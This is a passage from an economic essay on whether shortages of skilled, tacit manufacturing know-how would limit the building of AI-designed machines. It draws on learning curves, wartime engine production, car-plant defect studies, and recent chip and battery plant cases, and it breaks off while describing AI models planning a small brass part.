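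Tupolev's engineers could do this because they had been designing aircraft for decades and had the support of a large industry. The copy's engines belonged to a Soviet family that had begun in the 1930s with an American licence. People who already know how to make similar machines can therefore learn a great deal from an example. The workers at Tangshan had an advanced furnace, but seem to have lacked the background to learn from it.

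### What changes when writing is cheap

Knowledge may stay in people's heads because nobody can write it down or because doing so isn't worthwhile. The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in 2000 that researchers too readily assume the first explanation, and that costs and benefits largely determine how much people codify. They also pointed out that knowledge can look tacit to outsiders when a group's members know its written rules so well that they no longer consult them. A machinist who reads "½-20 UNF 2A" without opening a handbook relies on written rules in a similar way.

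Writing down a skill can take more time than it saves. Suppose a machinist would need 40 hours to describe how to set up a difficult job, and the notes would save five hours of teaching per newcomer. Writing them would save time only if more than eight newcomers used them. Most small shops would never have that many, which fits Karvonen's account of machinists. If an AI system that watched the job could produce equally good notes with four hours of the machinist's help, they would save time even if only one newcomer used them.

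Even when writing a document would benefit society more than it costs, the writer may not receive enough of the benefit to justify the work. Juhász and colleagues point out that any number of people can use a document without using it up, so private firms tend to produce too few. This gave the Japanese government a reason to pay its translators. AI makes translation very cheap, and a similar fall in the cost of writing would reduce the need for such subsidies.

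Records that were easy to make would have helped in several of these cases. If the NNSA had recorded Fogbank production thoroughly in the 1980s, its new staff would have had less to rediscover. The Glasgow team could have learned about the short thread from one clear sentence. A camera and a sensitive balance might even have recorded the right amount of grease.

Making knowledge easier to write down would not have ended the secrecy among the British laser scientists, who kept quiet because they were competing. It could also make experts more reluctant to share what they know, since an AI system could pass a machinist's methods to every rival shop at once.

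Even if everyone had cooperated, a video of a working TEA laser would have shown the capacitor in its frame without showing that the capacitor's position mattered. An AI system could help by comparing many lasers that worked with many that failed. But in 1971 there were only a few to compare, and even a finished laser might work only one day in five.

Even with perfect notes, a beginner at Tangshan might not have known why a step mattered or when to depart from it. AI could explain each step, so people would need less training to use the notes. How well it can do this depends on how much practical knowledge it has.

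Manufacturers can also build the skill into a product, and Willy Shih argues that toolmakers have done so. Collins mentions ready-made equipment as one way a difficult experiment becomes routine. By the time he published his laser study, two Canadian firms were manufacturing TEA lasers. One British laboratory had failed to build its own and bought one instead, which gave it a working laser without its having to learn how to make one.

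When a design is new, there is at first no building experience to record. The Canadians who invented the TEA laser had no working model to visit, and they succeeded by trial and error after others had told them the idea could not work. The first people to build a machine designed by an AI system will be in much the same position. Good notes from their first attempt could make the second much easier.

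## How fast a skilled workforce can be built

Factories usually build the second copy of a new product faster than the first, and the hundredth much faster still. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed a formula for this learning curve, the regular fall in cost or labour hours per unit as the number of units made grows. Written for labour hours, Wright's law is

h(n) = h(1) × n^(−b)

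where h(n) is the number of hours that unit n takes, and b sets how quickly the hours fall. Each doubling of the number built multiplies the hours by 2^(−b). Wright and many later researchers found a fall of about 20 percent per doubling for aircraft, which makes 2^(−b) equal to 0.8 and b about 0.32. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the hundredth about 230, or 23 percent of the first unit's hours.

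Each copy of a machine takes fewer hours than the one before, so building many different machines takes more labour than building the same number of one kind. On these figures, 100 copies of one machine would take about 33,000 hours, while ten copies each of ten different machines would take about 63,000 if nothing the workers learned on one machine helped with the next. A factory that kept receiving new designs from an AI system would stay near the slow end of the curve unless the designs had a lot in common.

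A learning curve shows how quickly labor hours per unit fall, but not why they fall. Workers may become more skilled, but managers may also rearrange the work, engineers may correct the design, and owners may buy better machines. A steep learning curve by itself is therefore poor evidence that people acquire skill quickly.

### Shipyards and arms factories in wartime

In the Second World War, governments needed weapons urgently and cared much less than usual about the price. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo ship, and many of their builders had never worked in a shipyard before. A Liberty ship took around eight months to build at first and about six weeks by 1943. For decades economists treated this speed-up as a classic case of a workforce learning on the job.

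Peter Thompson re-examined the case in 2001 with better figures on the yards' equipment. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, he found that earlier studies had greatly overestimated the learning, and that output per worker rose mostly because the yards had more capital. Thompson also found that the yards had gained some of their speed by accepting lower quality. A 1945 study cited by Lafond and colleagues found that the rate of improvement varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard. New welders presumably learned at much the same speed everywhere, so the difference probably came from how well managers ran the yards.

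Lafond and colleagues use the war to separate the effect of experience from other causes of falling costs. This is difficult in peacetime because a product sells more as it gets cheaper, so high output may be a result of low costs. Output also tends to grow at a steady rate, so experience increases steadily over time, and nobody can tell whether costs fell because the factory had made more units or because technology in general had improved.

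Wartime orders followed battlefield needs, so output rose steeply, levelled off and fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling throughout, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of output.

The table gives the main results. It separates the effect of experience from a time trend, meaning improvement that came as the months passed, regardless of how many units a factory had made.

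| What Lafond and colleagues measured | Fall with each doubling of experience | Share of the total fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14 percent | 33 percent |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4 percent | 60 percent |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7 percent | 54 percent |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally to improvement. Urgent orders can therefore speed up improvement, but much of it may still take time. The estimate based on contract prices is not very robust, since the effect of experience disappears when each branch is given its own time trend. The estimate based on labour hours is more robust.

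Labour hours also fell about eight times as fast per month as total unit costs. Most of the labour figures come from aircraft, which improved unusually quickly. Factories were also buying machinery, which saves labour but costs money. Even the effect of experience includes any research or new equipment that grew along with production, and Lafond and colleagues do not try to separate these from what workers learned. The effect of workers' learning must be smaller than the table's figures for experience, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

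The wartime gains also depended on keeping designs fixed. Boeing had built only 134 B-17 bombers when it froze the main design, and nearly 7,000 followed. Aircraft factories commonly built a standard model and sent it to separate centres to be fitted with weapons, since the weapons changed more often. Ford attributed some of the delay at its Willow Run bomber plant to demands for design changes. A manufacturer with AI designers would also have to resist changing its product too often, because a better version might be available every week.

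### Redrawing the Merlin engine

Britain's production of the Rolls-Royce Merlin, which powered the Spitfire fighter and the Lancaster bomber, shows how a factory can manage with less-skilled workers. Rolls-Royce had drawn the engine for a small, skilled workforce that expected to make a few hundred, according to a contributor to the forum discussion *Merlins > Packard vs RR*. The drawings allowed parts to vary enough that fitters had to adjust some by hand.

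Tighter tolerances can reduce the skill needed to assemble parts. Suppose a shaft turns inside a hole, and the diameter of each can vary by four thousandths of an inch. The gap between them can then vary by eight thousandths, so some pairs will bind and others will rattle. A skilled fitter has to choose parts that suit each other or file them until they fit. If the drawings allow each diameter to vary by only one thousandth, the gap varies by at most two thousandths, and a novice can put any shaft into any hole.

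In his memoir, the Rolls-Royce engineer Stanley Hooker described how Ford's British company took on the Merlin engine. According to a discussion on a pilots' forum, *Stanley Hooker "Not Much of an Engineer"* (2018), Hooker expected Ford to complain that Rolls-Royce's tolerances were too tight, but Ford complained that they were too loose. By Hooker's account, Ford took a year to produce new drawings.

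The government approached Ford in October 1939, and a new factory at Trafford Park in Manchester was ready in May 1941. *Trafford's War Machines*, from Exploring Trafford's Heritage, records that Ford split the work into small tasks so it could employ people who had never worked in manufacturing. More than 17,000 people, including 7,000 women, worked there and produced over 30,000 engines by 1945.

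Other British factories used the same methods. The Warwickshire Industrial Archaeology Society's *Wartime Shadow Factory System* explains that a part from one factory had to work in an engine from another. The factories achieved this with gauges, special tools, identical processes, and jigs and fixtures, which hold a part in the right place while someone works on it. Most of the workers were unskilled or semi-skilled. Some Merlin parts had to be accurate to within a quarter of a thousandth of an inch, and *Motors for Spitfires*, a 1942 newspaper report on one of the factories, says women did most of the delicate inspection.

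Training for such jobs was short. A woman who helped build Lancasters at the nearby Metropolitan-Vickers works recalled three weeks in a training school, after which a male colleague showed her how to drill a rivet and do other tasks. Linotype, which had made printing machinery before the war, taught 1,171 people in its own schools to do jobs such as milling, turning, welding and grinding. Exploring Trafford's Heritage does not give the length of those courses, but they were meant to teach parts of a trade that employers had previously reserved for skilled workers.

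Skilled people had to do a great deal of work before the novices could start. Draughtsmen redrew the parts, production engineers divided up the tasks, and toolmakers built the jigs and gauges. The American car maker Packard also took on the Merlin. According to the discussion of Hooker's memoir, it had to make its own taps and dies to cut the engine's British screw threads because no other company had the capacity, which caused some delay. Ford's factory opened nineteen months after the government approached the company, whereas a new riveter needed three weeks.

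Ford's approach also made sense only because Britain wanted so many engines. Spending a year on redrawing would not have been worthwhile if it had wanted thirty instead of 30,000. Relying on skilled fitters was reasonable for the number of engines Rolls-Royce had expected to make. An AI system might now do much of the redrawing in days, which would make Ford's approach worthwhile for smaller runs, but someone would still have to make the jigs and gauges and test them.

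Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41* describes the same combination across the aircraft industry. Manufacturers recruited large numbers of unskilled workers, and engine makers borrowed equipment and processes from the car industry. But manufacturers could not produce aircraft in quantity until they had standardised them, and the change from biplanes to all-metal monoplanes in the mid-1930s delayed standardisation. The government began its first major rearmament plan in 1935, so Britain had several years to prepare before it needed wartime output.

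A factory can change products faster when it already has suitable workers and equipment. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) gives the example of a Ford car-parts plant in Michigan that made no ventilators before the COVID-19 pandemic and then built 50,000 within five months. Ford used an existing ventilator design, and the plant's workers already knew how to assemble parts in large numbers. The case is weak evidence of how quickly the plant could have built the first examples of an unfamiliar machine.

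### Where a factory keeps what it learns

If new workers can perform well within weeks, much of a factory's knowledge may not be stored in its workers. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) provides unusually detailed evidence from an American carmaker. The study followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant that had just rearranged its production line and begun making a redesigned model. Software recorded defects at several hundred points along the line.

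When regular production began in August, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the production year about 10. Defects fell by roughly 19 percent each time the number of cars built doubled, close to the rate at which labour hours fell for Wright's aircraft. The plant's equipment hardly changed during the year, so new machinery cannot explain the improvement.

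Seven weeks after the start, the plant added a second shift of new workers. They trained on the line by spending a week watching the people who already did their jobs. From the beginning, the new shift had slightly fewer defects per car than the original shift did at that point, and over the year its defect rate averaged 5 to 10 percent lower.

Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the knowledge was in the plant's equipment and organisation. For example, engineers might have adjusted a tool or moved a rack of parts, and the new shift would benefit without knowing the reason for the change. The original workers may instead have passed on what they knew during the week of observation. Levitt and colleagues doubt this, partly because it would explain why the new shift was as good as the original one but not why it was better. On either explanation, newcomers needed about a week to match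 people who had been learning for nearly two months.

The pattern of defects suggests that they depended more on the plant than on individual workers. A fifth of the workstations produced more than 80 percent of the defects, and stations with many defects on one shift tended to have many on the other, even though different people worked at them. Levitt and colleagues estimate that cutting absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by only about 1 percent.

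Absences are a weak test, however, because the plant's workers rotated through one another's tasks within teams, so someone who knew the job could usually cover for a missing colleague. Losing a whole team, or the engineers who knew how the line fitted together, might have done much more damage. Workers also helped to produce the knowledge even if they did not store it. A worker might, for example, report that a bolt keeps jamming so that an engineer can fix the problem. In the 2013 version of the study, Levitt and colleagues call workers an important conduit for learning, and relate this to the plant's systems for measuring and improving its own performance.

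The plant's experience was much less useful when the product changed. In December it began making a second version of the car with similar mechanical parts but different styling. The new version had far more defects than the original and took four weeks to catch up. A third version, introduced in March, still averaged about 16 defects per car in the last twelve weeks of the year, compared with about 8 for the others. While the plant was getting the third version into production, defects on the original rose by almost 30 percent, probably because staff who had been solving its problems were busy elsewhere. A factory that makes many AI-generated designs could have the same trouble or worse, since these three versions were closely related and the same workers built them on the same line.

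Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) compare learning across many activities. Gains range from a few percent in some tasks people do alone to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes. The contrast suggests that the steepest learning curves come in large part from coordination, which a group can improve without any member becoming much more dexterous. Jovanovic and Nyarko also note that much of what looks like learning comes from costly early investments in training staff, assigning extra engineers and getting new equipment running.

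A factory's accumulated knowledge can also fade. Benkard's 2000 study of aircraft production found that manufacturers lose knowledge when output falls, so the hours needed to build each aircraft rise again. Lafond and colleagues list this study among several whose results became unstable after the researchers allowed for a time trend, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes a reply to Benkard by economists who studied two airliners, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011, before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. The economists attribute this to supervisors and managers, who stayed at work and kept the knowledge of how to build the aircraft.

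A strike is a mild test because most workers come back. When orders fall for years, a company lays people off and may not be able to rehire them. But even high turnover does not always cause much forgetting. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used detailed records from the wartime yards and found that the shipbuilders forgot much less than earlier studies had reported, and perhaps nothing. The yards were building the same ship repeatedly, and they always had someone who knew the method and could show new recruits.

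Levitt and colleagues estimate that the car plant lost 3 to 7 percent of its accumulated experience each week. Defects depended only weakly on experience, so losing 5 percent of it would raise defects by about 1.5 percent, which a plant in regular production would quickly make up. Fogbank production had stopped and nearly all the experienced staff had left, and recovery took about two years. An organisation can apparently replace many of its workers without much harm if production continues and the people who understand the whole process stay.

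### Skills that take years

Toolmakers, production engineers and experienced supervisors made quick training possible in these factories, and there is less evidence that they can be trained quickly themselves. During the Industrial Revolution, for example, British industries drew on skills that had built up in older trades. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) compare how England's counties developed between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew in places that started with low wages and strong mechanical skills. Literacy, banks and nearness to coal explain little of the difference between counties.

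*Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (2022), a more detailed account of the same research, finds that the number of mechanically skilled craftsmen in a county in the late eighteenth century explains much of its textile employment in 1831. The supply of craftsmen varied partly because training cost more in some places, as the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship shows. This makes it less likely that craftsmen had simply moved to where industry was about to grow, although a comparison of 41 counties cannot rule out every other cause.

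Many of these craftsmen had not trained to build textile machinery. Britain had unusually many makers of watches and of instruments for navigation and surveying, and their skill with small, accurate metal parts was also useful for other machines. Mokyr argues that workers such as millwrights and instrument makers put inventors' blueprints and models into practice, and that they learned their skills mainly through apprenticeship. *Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution* adds that the apprenticeship system adapted easily when the skills in demand changed.

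From the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, governments and industrialists in continental Europe eagerly recruited English and Scottish mechanics to install, maintain and run complex equipment. They evidently found it quicker to hire a skilled foreigner than to wait for local people to learn. Countries could do the same now if AI produced more designs than their own workers could build. But if every country needed the same people, recruiting abroad would only move the shortage from one country to another.

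Skilled trades still take years to learn. American toolmaking apprenticeships usually last four or five years, and apprenticeships in pipefitting, a common route into welding pipes for power stations, last about five. A nuclear-grade welder also has to pass practical tests and keep practicing. Under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) welding code, a welder who goes six months without using a welding process loses the qualification for it.

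These periods are probably longer than necessary, since a master can gain by prolonging the training, as in Garicano and Rayo's model. Apprentices also spend much of their time on production, and a government that needed skilled workers quickly could pay for them to spend more time practising and less on routine work such as sawing bar stock. This might shorten a four-year apprenticeship considerably, but the wartime record is a poor guide to how much, because the wartime schools taught people particular jobs and did not try to make them all toolmakers.

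Welding can be either kind of skill. A wartime recruit could learn to make one type of joint, in one position, on steel of one thickness, and repeat it all day. The recruit became useful in weeks because somebody else had decided how to do the job and arranged for mistakes to show up early. A nuclear welder may have to work around the back of a pipe in a cramped space, and the inspector will X-ray the weld for internal flaws. Learning to do this takes years because the conditions vary, good practice is expensive, and there may be nobody nearby to say what to do when something looks wrong.

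Toolmakers get even less help from repetition. A jig or a die is often the only one of its kind, so the toolmaker is nearly always at the first unit on Wright's curve. Experience still helps, but it has to come from many different jobs. Making the first examples of a new AI-designed machine is similar work, so the workers a factory would need first are the ones who take longest to train.

Teaching capacity limits how fast the number of toolmakers can grow. If each toolmaker trains one apprentice at a time and training takes four years, their number can only double every four years, even if nobody retires. In Binder's calculations for a fully automated economy, the stock of machinery could double in about a year, or grow sixteenfold in four. Human toolmakers could keep up only if each one supported about eight times as much machinery as before. Wartime factories achieved something like this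 by making thousands of identical engines from one set of drawings, but it would be much harder in factories that kept changing what they made.

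## Whether skill shortages limit production today

If a lack of skilled workers already limits production, new factories should be opening late because too few people can install or run the equipment, and those workers' wages should be rising. Both signs are hard to interpret. A company that misses a deadline usually has several reasons and may prefer to cite the one for which it is least responsible. Employers also have an interest in warning of a shortage, since governments usually respond with visas and public money for training.

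### Chip plants in Arizona

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the dominant maker of advanced chips, is building factories near Phoenix, Arizona. In July 2023 it said the first would probably start production in 2025 instead of late 2024. Fortune (2023) reported that TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a lack of workers with the expertise to build a chip factory and said the company might fly in technicians from Taiwan to train local people. According to Fortune (2024), TSMC was short of people who could install advanced equipment. Workers also complained about safety and management, and TSMC reached an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023.

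The first plant began high-volume production in the last quarter of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's Arizona Fab 21 mass produces 4nm chips at a higher price*. That is about when TSMC had originally hoped to start, so most of the delay that Liu announced never happened. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American division told a webinar that the plant's early yield, the share of chips that are usable, was about 4 percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan, according to an attendee cited by Taipei Times (2024). Three months later TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said only that the yields were comparable.

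TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that a company can move process knowledge to another continent within a few years if it already has the knowledge and wants to share it. This is consistent with Wang's view that instructions are not enough to make chips, because TSMC had plenty of experienced people to draw on.

Wei told a university audience in January 2025 that building the plant still took at least twice as long as it would have in Taiwan. He listed permits first among the causes, Lee reported for Reuters. There were few regulations for building chip plants, so TSMC spent $35 million establishing 18,000 rules. Chemicals cost five times as much as in Taiwan, so the company shipped sulphuric acid across the Pacific to Los Angeles and trucked it from there. Wei also named a shortage of skilled workers. TSMC brought half its construction workers from Texas, which raised its costs but allowed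 it to build the plant.

Exyte, a company that designs and builds chip plants, gives similar figures of 38 months in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that Exyte attributes the difference to permits and to American builders not working around the clock. The lack of night work may partly reflect a labour shortage, since building at night takes more workers.

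More recent evidence from TSMC is mixed. In mid-2025 Wei said he had told President Trump that a lack of skilled labour would make it "very, very difficult" to finish a $100 billion expansion in Arizona in five years (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, however, the company brought forward the start of production at its second Arizona plant from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). A Taiwanese official who visited in May said the site had made a $514 million profit in 2025, but that TSMC still had trouble with labour, visas, water and power (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges*, 2026). The official did not say how serious the labour shortage was.

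In July 2026 TSMC added another $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief said the company foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, and Wei said the schedule would depend mostly on the market and customers. Executives have a reason to sound confident to investors, just as they had a reason to stress the skill shortage while negotiating with the American government in 2023. But TSMC probably wouldn't commit so much money if it expected to be unable to staff the plants.

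Factories nevertheless cannot make enough of the chips that have already been designed. Wei told the same investors that demand was far ahead of supply, and that developing a new generation of chip technology, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Some of that time is spent constructing buildings and waiting for tools, and some is spent finding out why chips fail. Production is therefore slow to respond to demand, but Wei did not say how much time each part takes, so the figure does not establish that skilled labour is the reason.

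### A raid on a battery plant in Georgia

On 4 September 2025, US immigration officers arrested roughly 475 people at Hyundai's manufacturing campus near Savannah, Georgia, where Hyundai and the Korean company LG Energy Solution were finishing a battery factory. More than 300 were Koreans who had been installing machinery and training American workers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The raid therefore removed many of the factory's experts but left the building, machines and documents in place.

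Work stopped at an EV battery plant in Georgia after an ICE raid. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Opening of Georgia EV battery plant to be delayed after ICE raid* (2025) describes a factory that looked ready from outside, and people familiar with the project told the newspaper that it had reached test runs. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, predicted a delay of two to three months because too few workers had the right expertise. Hyundai could not fill the gap from its own staff. "We don't build batteries, right? So this is not our knowledge," Muñoz said in Axios' *ICE raid will delay Hyundai's construction plans in Georgia, CEO says* (2025).

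The direct cause was immigration enforcement. Officials accused the Koreans of having expired or unsuitable visas, and a White House spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that foreign workers on such projects needed proper authorisation. The skill was not scarce in Korea, and many of the workers later got new visas and returned to the US, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Hyundai-LGES Georgia plant manages regulatory costs ahead of delayed opening*. But the arrests would hardly have affected the schedule if enough people in Georgia had known how to set up a battery line.

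It is unclear how much time the plant lost. At the time of the raid, the Atlanta newspaper reported that the plant was due to open in early 2026, but it later gave the planned opening as late 2025. The plant opened in April 2026 (Electrek, 2026), so it was between one and six months late. Muñoz said the company had caught up and was "launching on time".

Hyundai's other new battery plant in Georgia, a joint venture with SK On, also started production late, although the officers did not raid it. Kothari notes in *Hyundai's $5 Billion EV Battery Plant In Georgia Powers Up* that its owners expected production to begin in 2025. It began in June 2026, at least five months late, so the delay was about as long as the raided plant's, if not longer. Kothari adds that weak demand for electric cars makes it unclear when the SK On plant will expand production. An older SK On battery plant nearby laid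 off 958 people, more than a third of its staff, in March 2026.

In such a market, the raid probably had little or no effect on how many cars Hyundai made. *Hyundai Battery Plant Faces at Least 2-3 Month Startup Delay Following Raid* (Eckert, 2025) reports that the company planned to buy batteries from other plants during the delay. The finished factory also didn't need hundreds of Korean experts to run it. By April 2026 it had more than 500 employees, and Muñoz said the "vast majority" of those who would make the batteries were local. As in the wartime engine factories, specialists were essential only while other people were learning to do the daily work.

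### Chinese engineers leave Foxconn's Indian factories

By July 2025, Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones for Apple, had recalled more than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians from factories already running in India, according to Inc42's *Foxconn Recalls Chinese Engineers From Indian iPhone Plants*. A second recall followed in August at a Foxconn factory that makes metal cases and display modules. Deccan Herald reported that the reason was unclear, though many reports pointed to a suspected effort by Beijing to slow the movement of manufacturing out of China.

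Production seems to have continued much as before. According to Gulf News' *Apple ramps up iPhone 17, Foxconn pulls more Chinese engineers*, Foxconn sent in Taiwanese engineers and switched the machines' language from Chinese to English, and preparations for the iPhone 17 were on track. In September a senior Indian official, S. Krishnan, said that operations "did not really suffer significantly". Krishnan is not a neutral judge, since his ministry wants Foxconn to invest in India, but the explanation Lee reports from him is plausible. Foxconn had been at its plant near Chennai for five years, and workers there could take over some of the work with help from Taiwanese and American colleagues.

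The difference from Georgia is what one would expect from Levitt and colleagues' study of a car plant. A factory that has run for years has much of its knowledge in its equipment, routines and local staff, and a factory still in test runs has built up much less of it.

The recalls may also have slowed the growth of production, an effect that would be harder to see. Apple wanted India to produce 60 million iPhones in 2025, up from 35 to 40 million the year before, and the Chinese engineers had been helping to train local workers. Any slowdown could also have come from a lack of machinery, because the Chinese government had tried to stop exports of production machinery to India, according to heise online's *iPhone production in India*.

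### Copying a machine that only one company makes

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, which cost around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. China's project to build its own has money, thousands of engineers and strong political support, so it comes close to showing what other limits remain.

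Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype lithography machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and people close to the project said this would have been nearly impossible without them. China's drive to recruit semiconductor experts from abroad offered signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed receive a bonus. The project is apparently trying to record the experience of a few veterans and these graduates so that others can use it.

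The prototype had produced extreme-ultraviolet light but no working chips as of August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. They attributed the prototype's weakness mainly to a shortage of parts. Export controls keep out the optical systems that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, so the project salvages components from older machines.

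A shortage of parts can result from a shortage of skills earlier in the supply chain. China could in principle make its own mirrors, and its research institutes are trying, but each Zeiss mirror takes months to produce and the Chinese optics still need a lot of refinement. Export controls explain why China can't buy good mirrors, but a lack of process knowledge in optics is probably a large part of why a country with so many engineers still can't make them.

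In July 2026 Reuters reported that China had started producing its own deep-ultraviolet machines, which are less advanced than EUV ones. James puts output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. In the autumn a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, exhibited a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that an earlier series of ASML machines began with 125 to 150 watts, which was still too little for high-volume production. The start-up also seems to measure its light before the losses that ASML's figure allows for, which would make the real gap wider.

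Experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially viable machine within ten years. One of them thinks the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States to lift its restrictions. ASML took eighteen years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If the insiders are right about 2030, China will have gone from a prototype to its first chips in about five years, though first chips are a much easier goal than reliable mass production. In that case, hiring experienced people and having a finished machine to study would have saved a great deal of time. On either forecast, China still has years of practical work to do, even though it knows the design works.

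### Counting vacancies

These cases all involve unusual equipment and a few hundred or a few thousand specialists. A more general claim is that American factories can't find enough workers of any kind. The figures most often quoted to support it come from the consulting firm Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, the workforce arm of an industry lobby, the National Association of Manufacturers. The two organizations project that US manufacturers could need 3.8 million workers by 2033, and that 1.9 million of those jobs could go unfilled. Automation World's *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem* repeats both figures.

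The figure of 3.8 million workers is less alarming than it sounds, because most of them would replace people who retire. Spread over about ten years, the 3.8 million come to roughly 3 percent of the present manufacturing workforce a year. The figure of 1.9 million applies only if nobody addresses the lack of skills and applicants. Employers who could not fill half their vacancies would probably raise pay, train people or buy machines, so this figure is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

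A 2026 study by the same two organisations covers technicians, such as those who maintain and calibrate equipment. Deloitte estimates that US employers may have to fill 2.3 million technician openings between 2025 and 2030, in occupations that employed just over 4.5 million people in 2025. The estimate uses government statistics that count an opening whenever a new job appears or someone leaves the occupation. A company that employs 100 technicians, adds one each year and replaces nine who retire or change occupation would have 50 openings in five years, even if it filled each one within a week. The estimate therefore measures how much hiring employers will do, and is weak evidence of how hard that hiring will be. It also covers all industries, including construction and retail, where many technicians are not involved in making goods.

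The study's projection that technician jobs in manufacturing could grow six times as fast as production jobs is also fragile. Deloitte takes each occupation's average growth from 2010 to 2025 and assumes it will continue. Manufacturing employment was near its lowest point in 2010 after a severe recession, so some of the growth since then was recovery.

The same data contain some evidence against a severe shortage. The number of industrial machinery mechanics in US manufacturing rose by 47 percent between 2010 and 2025, or about 2.6 percent a year. Employers evidently found many more mechanics, although they might have hired even more if they had been available.

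### The wage test

Many economists doubt reports of a shortage unless wages are rising. If machinists are scarce, shops should outbid each other for them, and machinists' pay should rise faster than other workers' pay. If an employer can't hire a machinist at $25 an hour but could at $32, machinists may be available, and the employer is unable or unwilling to pay enough to hire one.

By this test, the shortage of lithography experts is real, because employers don't pay $700,000 signing bonuses for a common skill. American manufacturing as a whole looks different. In *Are Manufacturing Jobs Still Good Jobs?*, a Federal Reserve study, Bayard and colleagues (2022) found that the extra pay manufacturing workers once earned over comparable workers elsewhere had disappeared, which they attributed largely to the decline of unions. Whatever the reason, employers across the industry were not bidding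 workers away from other jobs. Pay could still have been rising for a small group, such as toolmakers, without showing up in the average.

Another way to test the claim is to ask employers. In 2012 and 2013, Andrew Weaver and Paul Osterman asked a representative sample of American manufacturing plants what skills they needed and how long their vacancies lasted. *Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing* (2017) reports that three-quarters of the plants showed no sign of difficulty in hiring production workers, and that high-tech plants had no more trouble than others. Unemployment was still high during the survey, and hiring was easier than it later became, so the results are better evidence against claims of a shortage made then than against those made in 2026. The survey also covered ordinary production workers, whereas the Arizona and Georgia plants needed people to install equipment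 that few Americans had ever seen.

The wage test can miss some shortages. Suppose a shop employs 20 machinists at $30 an hour and could attract another for $34. If it has to raise everyone to $34 to avoid resentment, the new machinist costs $34 plus 20 times $4, or $114 an hour. The shop may reasonably leave the job vacant and turn down work, so wages stay low even though another machinist would be worth much more than $34 an hour to it. This explanation is weaker over long periods, because a new firm with no existing staff could offer $34 and take the work.

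Companies also find ways to share scarce people. Automation World describes a company in Georgia that builds automated warehouses for large retailers. Its customers could not run the systems. The company sent operators to teach them, but this failed because the operators didn't know how to pass on what they knew. The company now leases its mechanics to the customers and is hiring 300 more technicians in one year. A lack of skill limited each customer, but a specialist firm that could hire and train many people found a profitable way around it.

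Today's wages and vacancies also reflect how many new factories and products companies are launching. If a crew of 300 specialists needs six months to get a battery plant running, two crews can start four plants a year, and no shortage appears if companies want to open four. If AI-generated designs led companies to want forty, they would need twenty crews, and the statistics for 2026 are little help in estimating how long it would take to find the other eighteen.

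## How much practical know-how AI systems have

Training eighteen more crews would be much easier if an AI system could tell the recruits most of what the specialists know. Large written tests of industrial knowledge give little idea of whether it can. For example, *IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 43,282 questions about seven industries. A language model wrote each question from a passage in a standard, research paper or textbook, and the answer had to follow from that passage. Even the questions about diagnosing faults therefore test knowledge that has already been written down. Better evidence comes from asking an AI system to plan a real job, or from having a novice use it to do one.

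### Planning a slender brass part

In April 2025 Karvonen asked the leading models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a computer-controlled lathe and milling machine. The part is a rod 3/16 inch in diameter and more than ten times as long as it is thick, with two flats and a few small holes. Karvonen says most machinists in a prototype shop would consider it routine.

Most of the models failed because they could not read the picture. The Anthropic and OpenAI models missed the flats or described holes that weren't there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four, so only its plans are useful for judging physical reasoning.

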